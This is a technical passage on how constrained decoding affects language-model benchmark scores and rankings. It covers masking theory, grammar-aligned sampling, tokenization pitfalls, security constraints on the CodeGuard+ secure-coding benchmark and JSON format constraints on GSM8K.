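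A reasoning constraint restricts the working before the answer, for example by forcing every response to begin with "Let's think step by step".

### Why masking an answer cannot lower expected accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain premises, masking can't reduce expected accuracy. Hold the prompt and the reasoning text fixed, and apply the constraint only to the final answer. The probability of the right answer $Y^*$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the constraint allows the right answer, the mask never removes any of those tokens and only divides each one's probability by the allowed mass at that step. Over an answer of $T$ tokens, this gives

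$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z}$$

Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and neither can their product $Z$. Masking therefore multiplies the right answer's probability by $1/Z$, which is at least 1. For a two-token answer with probability 0.50 and allowed masses of 0.8 and 0.9, $Z$ is 0.72 and the masked probability is 0.69. If the model gives no probability to invalid tokens along this path, $Z$ equals 1 and the answer's probability stays the same.

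A simpler version of the same result holds for greedy decoding. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) point out in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* that if the model's unconstrained output is valid, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens leaves it unchanged. Any valid answer that was right without the mask is therefore still right with it.

The gain from masking depends on how much probability a model gives to invalid tokens, so masking can reverse a ranking without lowering either score. Suppose that on every item Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and invalid tokens none, while Model B gives the right answer 0.50 and invalid tokens 0.20 ($Z = 0.8$). Masking leaves A's score at 60 percent and raises B's from 50 to 62.5 percent.

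### Where the premises fail

Evaluators often break the first premise, a fixed prompt, by adding a request for JSON to the prompt when they apply the mask. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), that request, not the mask, causes most of the accuracy loss in open-weight models under format requirements.

The second premise is that the reasoning text stays fixed, which is false when the constraint also applies to the reasoning. In the extreme cases Nguyen and colleagues consider, a constraint that blocks all good reasoning and the right answer reduces accuracy to zero, and one that permits only good reasoning and right answers raises it to 100 percent. Real constraints block some good outputs and some bad ones, so they can raise or lower accuracy. Forcing the phrase "Let's think step by step" generally helped in their tests, but it lowered one model's accuracy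 on AIME 2026 by 6.6 percent.

The formula applies to any complete output, including the reasoning, so masking never reduces the probability of an output that it allows. Expected accuracy can fall by no more than the share of unconstrained outputs that the grader would mark correct but the mask would block. If the grader accepts only outputs that the mask allows, that share is zero, and masking can't lower expected accuracy even when the model reasons inside a JSON field. An evaluator can estimate the share by running the same prompt without the constraint and counting the correct outputs that the mask would have blocked.

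Forgetting to allow the Markdown code fence is a common way to block correct outputs. Chat models often put a JSON object between two lines of three backticks, with the word "json" on the first line. Many answer parsers strip this fence and read the object. A grammar that requires an opening brace as the first character blocks all fenced outputs, so the third premise, that the constraint allows the right answer, fails if the grader accepts fences. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced outputs as failures because their prompt asked for bare JSON, but they advise anyone who considers the fence acceptable to allow it in the grammar. They also found responses with reasoning in ordinary text before the JSON object. A mask that applies from the first token blocks these too, which moves the reasoning into the JSON object or removes it.

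In one experiment, researchers asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. When the researchers kept the same prompt but blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points compared with no constraint.

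The proof also assumes that the software samples directly from the masked probabilities. Nucleus sampling after the mask can break this assumption. Suppose that at one step a wrong answer has probability 0.85, the right answer 0.08 and an invalid token 0.07, and the threshold is $p = 0.9$. Without the mask, the nucleus contains both answers. Masking the invalid token raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.914, which is above the threshold by itself, so the nucleus no longer includes the right answer.

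Masking does not guarantee that every output will parse. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON object. Each brace is valid when the model writes it, but the output reaches the length limit before the model closes them all. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' tests, 96.8 percent of masked outputs were well-formed, compared with 95.2 percent without a mask.

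### Masking is not the same as conditioning on validity

A mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. This affects which valid output the model produces. Suppose the model starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. The probability that it then continues to a valid output is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Only one valid string starts with each token, and the right answer is the one that starts with B.

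Without a constraint, the right answer has probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. With masking, both first tokens are allowed because each can lead to a valid string, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. After that, only the valid continuation is allowed, so the right answer has probability 0.4. Another approach is to sample whole outputs from the model and keep only the valid ones, which gives the model's distribution conditioned on validity. Valid outputs have a total probability of $0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42$, so the right answer makes up $0.36/0.42$, or 85.7 percent, of those kept on average.

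| Output | No constraint | Step-by-step masking | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid string starting with A (wrong) | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
| Valid string starting with B (right) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.857 |
| Invalid | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Masking raised the right answer's probability from 0.36 to 0.40, as the no-loss result requires. But it multiplied the wrong valid string's probability by ten, because $Z$ is 0.1 on that string's path and 0.9 on the right answer's path. Masked greedy decoding would choose A and give the wrong answer every time.

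*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a shop's recommendation system. A customer asks for soccer shoes, and the model starts with "soccer", but the catalogue has no "soccer shoes", so the mask forces "soccer gloves". This raises the probability of "soccer gloves" from 0.06 to 0.6, above that of "used soccer shoes", which was over five times as likely as the gloves without the constraint.

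At any single step, masking is the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the size of the change as $\log(1/Z_t)$. In the example, the change is zero at the first step, 2.30 after A and 0.11 after B. Over the whole output, the divergence from the model's original distribution is 1.42 for masking and 0.87 for conditioning. Making the smallest change at each step does not give the smallest change overall, because the first step does not account for how much masking will change the probabilities later.

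The total probability a model gives to the tokens a constraint allows also depends on the text before the constraint. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first and applying the mask only to the final version. With the draft in its input, the model gives more probability to valid tokens, so the mask distorts its probabilities less. An evaluation that adds a draft changes the model's input as well as the mask.

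### Grammar-aligned decoding and its approximations

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample from the conditioned distribution in the last column of the table. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, defined the problem and showed what exact sampling would need. At each step, the software would have to weight every token by how likely the model is to finish with a valid output after it:

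$$Q(s_t) \propto P(s_t)\, c(s_t)$$

Here $c(s_t)$ is the probability that the model ends with a valid output if it continues without a mask. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the weights are 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.143 and 0.857. Ordinary masking replaces $c$ with 1 for any token that could lead to a valid output.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90 percent of the time. Under a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, that share fell to 30 percent, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced four more zeros. A model that gave all binary strings equal probability would produce 00000 half the time under this mask, although 00000 is one of 17 valid strings.

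Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, so researchers approximate it or avoid needing it.

**Rejection sampling** draws unconstrained outputs until one is valid. It gives exactly the right distribution, and in the example it would take 2.4 attempts on average. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were valid when the task was to write database test scripts.

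**Accepting or rejecting masked samples** spends fewer attempts on invalid text. Ye and colleagues draw an output with ordinary masking and accept it with probability $Z$, the product of the allowed probability masses along its path. In the example, about 60 of 100 masked draws give the A string and about 40 give the B string. The method would keep 6 of the A strings and 36 of the B strings, so B would have the correct share, 36 out of 42. If the software rejects a set number of samples in a row, it draws a new batch and picks one at random, with weights proportional to $Z$.

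**Adaptive sampling** uses earlier outputs to adjust later draws. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts out identical to masking and records how much probability the mask removed along each path. After drawing the A string once, it would lower its estimate of $c$ for A from 1 to 0.1, and the next draw would start with B 87 percent of the time. With realistic grammars, ASAp can need thousands of samples. On the database task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the target distribution than samples from ordinary masking.

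Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use **Markov chain Monte Carlo**, which starts from an output generated under the mask and repeatedly revises it. Each revision cuts the output at a random point and regenerates the rest under the mask. The method then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version and how likely each was to be generated under the mask.

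**Sequential Monte Carlo** extends many partial outputs in parallel, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Dang and colleagues improve it by blocking tokens that can't lead to a valid ending within the length limit and by estimating how likely a valid ending is.

**A learned correction** avoids repeated sampling. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the next token. Averaged across their grammars, this reduced divergence from the target to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was with ordinary masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

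*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion to reduce computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to write well under the grammar, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points over constrained greedy decoding. This training changes the model's weights, so a benchmark comparison should treat the result as a different model.

A distribution closer to the model's own is not always more accurate. If the A string were the right answer in the example, masking would be right 60 percent of the time and conditioning only 14.3 percent. In Park and colleagues' experiments, ASAp produced the correct solution to one program-writing problem in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another problem, ASAp produced 69 correct solutions and masking produced 363. Conditioning helps when the model tends to put more probability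 on right answers than on wrong answers that also satisfy the constraint.

Most evaluations with structured output measure ordinary masking. According to Dang and colleagues, OpenAI's commercial service and common open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar use it.

### When the grammar and the tokens do not line up

Grammars are defined over characters, but models generate tokens, and a single token can span more than one grammar symbol. Many vocabularies have a single token for a space followed by a quotation mark, or for a closing brace followed by a comma. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call these bridge tokens. A simple mask that only allows tokens matching one grammar symbol at a time blocks them, even when their characters are valid. The model must then produce the same characters, or different spacing, with tokens it would otherwise rarely generate. This violates the third premise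 of the no-loss result, which requires the mask to allow the right answer in the tokens the model would normally use.

Blocking bridge tokens can lower a model's score substantially. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer GSM8K problems in JSON. It scored 41.5 percent without a constraint, 41.8 percent with a mask that allowed all bridge tokens and 30.8 percent with one that blocked them all. It scored 10.0 percent when the mask allowed only the simpler bridge tokens, which was worse than allowing none. The researchers found that missing bridge tokens forced the model into irregular spacing, and that Llama-2 13B sometimes couldn't write a list of more than one object.

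Templates cause a related problem. To save time, some tools insert the fixed parts of the output, such as field names, without running the model, and they may split this text into different tokens than the model would have used. With the template tool Guidance, Mistral 7B's score fell from 41.5 to 34.5 percent and Llama-2 13B's from 26.2 to 15.2 percent. The difference in losses is an interaction, but Mistral stayed ahead. The share of well-formed outputs rose for both models, so a higher parse rate does not show that a constraint is harmless. Guidance reduces the problem with token healing, which removes the last token before a boundary and lets the model generate it again together with what follows. This corrects tokenization at the boundary but not inside the template.

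These tests used models and software from 2023 and 2024, and the tools may have improved since. The results still show that the same grammar can give different scores in different software, so a report on a constrained evaluation should name the tool and its version as well as the grammar.

Mismatches in leading spaces are easy to miss. Many vocabularies contain two versions of a word or digit, one with a space in front and one without. They look the same in a finished answer, but the model treats them as unrelated tokens. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. The rating changed depending on whether the mask allowed only digits with a leading space or only digits without one.

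In one study across eight models and four labelling tasks, tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5 to 10 percent. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models benefited, but the two Phi 3 models did not, so this choice can also change the gap between models. A newline before the answer had a similar effect and made the leading space matter less.

Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn poor internal representations of some tokens. Renormalisation could add to the problem. Suppose a model gives digits with a leading space a total probability of 0.98 and digits without one only 0.01. A mask that allows only digits without the space scales that 0.01 up to 1, so the rating depends on how the model split the 0.01 among them. If the answer parser ignores spaces, the evaluator can avoid this by making the leading space optional in the grammar.

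## How content constraints reordered models on a secure-coding benchmark

A content constraint goes beyond format and validity by requiring or forbidding particular text because someone expects this to improve the answer. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu et al., May 2024), the best-known test of content constraints in a model comparison, compared seven open models, from 2.7 to 34 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4. Changing the decoding method raised the score of StarCoder2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 38.88 to 59.56 percent, putting it ahead of GPT-4 and a model eleven times its size.

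Newer models have long since replaced all of these. The study still matters because its claim about decoding and rankings is so direct, and because later comparisons have some of the same weaknesses.

### Scoring security and correctness together

The benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts in Python, C and C++. Each prompt is the start of a program that the model has to finish. The prompts cover 34 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

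*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn et al., 2026) reproduces one of the C prompts. The program reads a directory name from the command line, and comments ask for code that lists the directory's contents with the `ls` command. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, pasted the name into an `ls` command and passed that command to `system()`, which runs it in a command shell. The completed program does what the prompt asked, but it is insecure because a user who types shell syntax instead of a directory name can make it run other commands.

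CodeGuard+ grades each program in two ways. Unit tests run it and check what it does. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, inspect the code without running it, and a program fails the security check if either one flags it. The main score, secure-pass@1, is the expected share of prompts that a single generated program solves both correctly and securely. With $N$ prompts, $n$ programs per prompt and $s_i$ programs that pass both checks on prompt $i$,

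$$\text{secure-pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n}$$

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one prompt. Eight pass the unit tests, six pass the analysers and five pass both. The model's pass@1 on that prompt is 80 percent and its secure-pass@1 is 50 percent. Fu and colleagues also define secure@1-pass, the chance that a program is secure given that it works, which here is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 percent.

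Earlier work used a more lenient metric, the security rate, which is the share of programs that the analysers accept after duplicates and programs that don't compile are removed. It doesn't include unit tests, so a program that does nothing counts as secure. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a comment stressing security at the top of each prompt raised StarCoder2-7B's security rate from 61.3 to 81.7 percent but lowered its secure-pass@1 from 45.5 to 13.7 percent. Many of the model's outputs contained only comments.

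### Constrained Beam Sampling step by step

Fu and colleagues write each constraint as a key phrase that the program must contain (a positive constraint) or must not contain (a negative constraint). For example, a C program might write a number as text into a fixed-size buffer. The function `sprintf` doesn't check whether the text fits, so a long number can overwrite neighbouring memory, while `snprintf` writes no more than a given maximum length. A suitable pair of constraints would require `snprintf` and forbid `sprintf`.

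Constrained Beam Sampling builds on beam sampling, which keeps $B$ partial programs and extends them at random. Let $B = 2$, and treat each function name as a single token. Suppose that when one partial program has to write the text, the model gives `sprintf` a probability of 0.7, `snprintf` 0.1 and all other tokens a combined 0.2.

1. **Block forbidden phrases.** The software masks `sprintf`, which leaves `snprintf` with 0.33 and the other tokens with 0.67.
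2. **Draw candidates.** It draws continuations at random from these probabilities. Both draws may well be other tokens, such as the start of a comment.
3. **Add the required phrase.** It also adds a candidate that continues with `snprintf`, whether or not a random draw picked it. For a phrase of several tokens, it adds the next missing token.
4. **Keep some of each kind.** It groups the candidates by how much of the required text they already contain, and takes the most probable candidate from each group in turn until it has $B$ of them. Here it keeps the `snprintf` candidate and the best of the others. Without the grouping, the added candidate would often lose to more probable ones and disappear.
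5. **Repeat until the programs end.** Only a program that contains every required phrase complies with the constraints.

The no-loss result for masking, described in the previous section, does not apply here. The negative constraint blocks some good programs, such as one that checks the length and then calls `sprintf` safely. The positive constraint can force the model to use `snprintf` where it makes no sense. A phrase is also only a proxy for security, because a program can call `snprintf` with the wrong length and still satisfy the constraint. Content constraints therefore help only to the extent that the chosen phrases correlate with secure, working programs.

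### How the scores and the order changed

The table gives secure-pass@1, in percent, for the two open models in the headline comparison and for GPT-4.

| Model | Nucleus sampling | Beam sampling | Constrained Beam Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.88 | 46.12 | 59.56 |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 46.54 | 46.58 | 57.97 |
| GPT-4 | 47.45 | not tested | not tested |

Under nucleus sampling, DeepseekCoder-33B leads StarCoder2-3B by 7.66 points. Under Constrained Beam Sampling it trails by 1.59. The interaction is therefore 9.25 points.

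Switching from nucleus to beam sampling, without any security constraints, accounts for 7.20 of the interaction's 9.25 points. It raised StarCoder2-3B by 7.24 points and DeepseekCoder-33B by only 0.04, which cut the larger model's lead to less than half a point. Adding the constraints then raised both scores by more, 13.44 points for StarCoder2-3B and 11.39 for DeepseekCoder-33B, but these gains differ by only 2.05. Nucleus sampling may make a small model pick more bad tokens, which beam sampling then filters out, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. An evaluator who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the whole change to the constraints.

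The same comparison can be made for every pair among the seven open models. Seven models form 21 pairs. Between nucleus sampling and Constrained Beam Sampling, 12 pairs keep their order, 8 reverse and 1 is tied. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, subtracts the reversed pairs from the preserved ones and divides by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{12 - 8}{21} \approx 0.19$$

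A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. A value of 0.19 means that a model's rank under nucleus sampling only weakly predicts its rank under constraints.

The low figure overstates the real change in ranking. Five of the seven constrained scores lie within three points of each other, so their order depends heavily on chance. Only three of the eight reversals are larger than the intervals Fu and colleagues report across random seeds. In two of them, Llama3-8B and DeepseekCoder-33B each change places with CodeLlama-34B. The third is between a model with security training and the same model without it. The reversal between StarCoder2-3B and DeepseekCoder-33B is not among the three. With 91 prompts, a lead of 1.59 points amounts to fewer than two prompts.

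The safest interpretation of the ranking is that the constraints gave most of the models similar scores near the top. With the constraints, a 3-billion-parameter model scored about as well as a 33-billion-parameter model that it had clearly trailed without them.

### Security training against constraints

The clearest reversal involves SVEN, a method for making models write more secure code. SVEN learns a prefix, a set of vectors given to the model along with the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fu and colleagues compared CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with and without SVEN.

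| Decoding | CodeGen | SVEN | SVEN minus CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 points |
| Constrained Beam Sampling | 51.25% | 46.26% | −4.99 points |

SVEN still led CodeGen by 2.53 points with unconstrained beam sampling. The constraints therefore caused nearly all of this reversal, unlike in the comparison of StarCoder2-3B and DeepseekCoder-33B. They raised CodeGen's score far more than SVEN's.

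An overlap between the two methods would explain this. SVEN's training and the key phrases both steer the model away from known weaknesses, so the training adds less security when the phrases are already in use, but it still makes the code less likely to work. Fu and colleagues conclude that SVEN improves security but reduces functional correctness, and the gap between its two scores supports this. Under nucleus sampling, SVEN's security rate was 71.91 percent, while its secure-pass@1, which also requires the code to work, was 29.14 percent.

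Wendlinger and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern with a different method, which steers a model towards secure code by adding a vector to its activations during generation. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, steering raised secure-pass@1 by 7.5 points without constraints (52.8 to 60.3 percent) but by only 1.2 points with them (62.4 to 63.5 percent), and the intervals for the two constrained scores overlap. On Llama3.1-8B, the benefit shrank from 3.2 to 2.4 points. Steered models never scored below unsteered ones, so the reversal seen with SVEN isn't a general rule. Anyone testing a security method should still use the decoding that the finished product will use, because a benefit measured under nucleus sampling may mostly disappear once constraints are added.

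### Whether the small models beat GPT-4

According to Fu and colleagues' project page, all six ordinary open models scored higher with constraints than GPT-4 did with nucleus sampling. The weakest of the six, CodeGen, scored 51.25 percent, compared with 47.45 percent for GPT-4. SVEN, the seventh open model, scored only 46.26 percent even with constraints. However, the open models and GPT-4 worked under very different conditions.

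People wrote the constraints for each prompt, using their knowledge of secure coding and of the weakness that the prompt was likely to trigger. If a prompt was likely to lead to a write outside an array, the constraints required a check on the array index. For the directory-listing prompt, a person who already knows that the danger is command injection can forbid `system()`. The open models therefore got a hint about what to avoid on every prompt, while GPT-4 got neither the constraints nor the same advice in words.

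The constrained models also had more attempts, because the software could generate up to 100 programs to obtain ten that complied with the constraints. The score therefore measures how often complying programs succeed, not how often a single attempt does. The check looks only for the key phrases, so it doesn't pick out the best programs after grading. Suppose, for example, that a model complies in 20 percent of attempts, that 60 percent of the complying programs are secure and correct, and that only 10 percent of the others are. A single attempt then succeeds $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$ of the time, but ten complying programs, gathered from about 50 attempts, would score 60 percent. Wendlinger and colleagues also object that the method returns no code when the required phrases are missing, which a programmer waiting for an answer would count as a failure.

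A fair test of the headline result would give GPT-4 the same security advice in its prompt. Fu and colleagues didn't run that test, but *RESCUE* (2025) reports a similar one with newer models. Its method collects lessons from past vulnerabilities, finds the ones relevant to a task and adds them to the prompt. The table gives secure-pass@1 on CodeGuard+, with CodeQL as the only analyser.

| Model | Without advice | With advice | Gain |
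|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2% | 64.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.7% | 56.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 63.0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.3% | 65.1% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7% | 65.6% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 |

With advice, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 64.8 percent and appears to have caught up with the far larger DeepSeek-V3, which scores 64.6 percent without it. When both models get the advice, DeepSeek-V3 leads by 4.9 points. The comparison with GPT-4 is also between a model with advice and a model, GPT-4, without it.

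The table also shows models changing order because of the prompt rather than the decoder. GPT-4o-mini leads Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 7 points without security advice but trails it by 1.8 points with the advice. Security information can therefore reorder models even when it is supplied as ordinary text in the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of Fu and colleagues' result came from constrained decoding itself.

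Gadey and colleagues found the same kind of effect in 2026. Their system, SEEK, uses a language model to predict which weaknesses a task might lead to, then looks up matching fixes. Adding these to the prompt raised the secure-pass@1 of five open models by 4.5 to 12.8 points. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most, going from 64.7 to 77.4 percent, so small models don't always benefit most from hints.

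GPT-4 would have needed to gain 12.1 points to match StarCoder2-3B. Across *RESCUE* and SEEK, advice in the prompt raised scores by 2.5 to 13.6 points, and advice written by a person for each prompt might raise them more. It is unclear whether such advice would have put GPT-4 ahead of StarCoder2-3B.

The comparison does support a narrower conclusion. If a team knows which weaknesses its software is likely to have and writes rules against them, a small open model constrained by those rules may produce more secure, working code than a much larger unconstrained model. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes the finding similarly, saying that constrained open models could beat "the unconstrained output of GPT-4". This doesn't imply that the small models have more knowledge of security.

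The comparisons among the open models are fairer because all of them were given the same prompts and constraints. Unequal hints therefore can't explain why their ranking changed. But some models may have needed the hints more than others. A model that already knew to use `snprintf` would gain little from a rule requiring it, so a ranking under constraints doesn't fully measure that knowledge.

### Later tests on newer models and other benchmarks

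Wendlinger and colleagues ran the constrained method again on CodeGuard+ with two newer models, averaging over ten runs. Secure-pass@1 rose from 49.7 to 59.2 percent for Llama3.1-8B and from 52.8 to 62.4 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. These gains confirm that the method raises scores on this benchmark, but they differ by only a tenth of a point, so the models stayed in the same order.

On CWEval, a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in five programming languages, the same two models gained only 2.3 and 2.4 points. CWEval checks security by running the programs instead of scanning the code. The smaller gains fit the view that much of the benefit on CodeGuard+ came from phrases that people had written for those prompts. Wendlinger and colleagues consider checks for fixed phrases ineffective on new datasets and tasks. They also found that constraints made the outputs more alike. On some tasks,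 nine of ten programs from a constrained and steered DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite were duplicates, so an evaluator learns little more from ten samples on those tasks than from one.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) tested the method on two much larger sets of Python tasks. On the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, it raised secure-pass@1 for CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and StarCoder-1B, so its effect clearly depended on the model. On the 1,201 tasks of SecCodePLT+, almost none of the security methods they tried improved any model's score.

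Without constraints, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote 146 BigCodeBench programs that worked but were insecure. With constraints, 31 of these became secure but stopped working. In 21 of the 31, the model had left out the risky code, and in one case it kept only the imports and the first line of the function. About 40 percent of the model's programs that had been both secure and correct also stopped working, compared with 9 percent of Mistral-7B's.

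Three features of this test make it an imperfect replication. Dai and colleagues put security advice such as "use snprintf" into the prompt as well as constraining the output, so their scores reflect both the prompt and the constraints. They also chose the constraints for each task by scanning the unconstrained model's programs for weaknesses. They acknowledge that identifying the weaknesses beforehand gives the method an advantage. Finally, most of the constrained programs from CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models that improved, had faulty indentation, which breaks Python code. Dai and colleagues corrected the indentation before running the unit tests. Without the correction, the method's results on both models would have been much worse.

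*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) steers decoding without key phrases. It runs a small model trained on secure code alongside the main model to shift the main model's token probabilities towards secure choices. *CoSec* reported that this improved the average security of six models by 5 to 37 percent and kept their code working. *RESCUE* retested the method on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, using the same 0.5-billion-parameter small model for both.

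| Benchmark and score | 7B model, plain → CoSec | 32B model, plain → CoSec |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+, secure-pass@1 | 51.2% → 52.8% | 59.3% → 41.9% |
| BigCodeBench, pass@1 | 45.2% → 19.0% | 54.1% → 52.7% |

On CodeGuard+, the larger model's 8.1-point lead became a 10.9-point deficit. That is a bigger reversal than any in Fu and colleagues' headline comparison, and neither model had a better helper. But scores fell for the 32B model on one benchmark and for the 7B model on the other, so the pattern has no simple link to size. *RESCUE* also built this version of CoSec as a baseline for its own method, and a fault in how it worked with the 32B model could have caused the drop. The result is good evidence that a decoding intervention can reorder two models, but weak evidence about which model is better suited to the intervention.

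Scoring security and correctness together has lasted better than the 2024 ranking. *CoGate* (2026), which also pairs a main model with a security model, cites evidence that measuring security alone can greatly overestimate how well a defence works. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a joint score as its main security measure for models that refine a whole text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right.

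The security half of the score depends on which tools check the code. Dai and colleagues examined 44 programs by hand, all written by Mistral-7B with SVEN, and judged 21 vulnerable. CodeQL had caught 2 of the 21. Another analyser, Bearer, caught 9 but also flagged 6 safe programs. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SVEN's 29.14 percent on CodeGuard+ is an upper limit, since extra analysers can only find more faults. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), 66.3 percent of SVEN's programs were secure according to CodeQL alone, but only 7.0 percent satisfied all the analysers and also worked.

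Missed vulnerabilities can distort a ranking if they inflate some models' scores more than others, and key phrases may cause this. Analysers look for known patterns in code, so a phrase such as `snprintf` may satisfy the analyser's rule as well as the constraint, even in a program that uses it wrongly. A constrained model could then gain more from missed vulnerabilities than an unconstrained one like GPT-4. CWEval avoids much of this problem by running the programs against actual attacks.

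## When format constraints change the order of small and large models

A format constraint can change the order of models even though it fixes only the shape of an answer and, unlike a rule that requires `snprintf`, doesn't hint at the right one. This happens because a benchmark gives no credit for an answer that its parser can't read. In the clearest cases, a small model scores higher than a larger one but loses its lead when a constraint makes the larger model's answers readable.

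### Three ways to get an answer in JSON

Nguyen and colleagues published a detailed test of this effect in October 2026, using ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and SmolLM families. The tasks included GSM8K, AIME 2026 and LastLetter, in which a model joins the last letters of four names. The harder LastLetter-Extended uses eight names.

They compared three ways of getting an answer in JSON:

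- **JSON only.** The whole response is one JSON object, with a `reason` field for the working and an `answer` field. The constraint applies from the first token.
- **Free reasoning, then JSON.** The model reasons in ordinary text and ends with a JSON object that holds only the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) introduced this method under the name In-Writing. The software turns on the mask when the model tries to end its response or has written 600 tokens, so the constrained answer comes after everything the model would have written anyway.
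- **A second model.** The tested model reasons in ordinary text, and Qwen3-32B then extracts the answer and writes the JSON. The constraint applies only to Qwen3-32B.

Each comparison used the same prompt with and without the constraint, and that prompt always described the required format. Scores are averages over three prompt wordings for the JSON-only method and nine for the other two. Decoding was greedy on GSM8K and both versions of LastLetter. Unless noted otherwise, the constrained scores below were obtained with both a format constraint and a validity constraint. The validity constraint required a non-negative whole number on GSM8K and the right number of letters on LastLetter.

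### Unreadable answers on GSM8K

With the JSON-only method and no constraint, Qwen3-4B outscored Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family with twice the size, by 28.6 points on GSM8K (85.3 versus 56.7 percent). With the constraint, Qwen3-8B led by 2.6 points (90.9 versus 88.3 percent).

The parse rates explain the reversal. An output that the grader can't read scores zero, so

$$\text{score} = \text{parse rate} \times \text{accuracy on the outputs that parse}$$

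Without the constraint, 62.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's outputs parsed, compared with 96.7 percent of Qwen3-4B's. The larger model was still slightly better at the mathematics. Dividing each score by its parse rate gives 90.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and 88.2 percent for Qwen3-4B.

The same division works for most of the nine models in this test. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Score, no constraint | Parse rate, no constraint | Score ÷ parse rate | Score with constraint |
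|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.8 | 98.6 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 96.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7 | 98.4 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.0 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 42.1 | 58.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 | 28.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | too few to tell | 86.7 |

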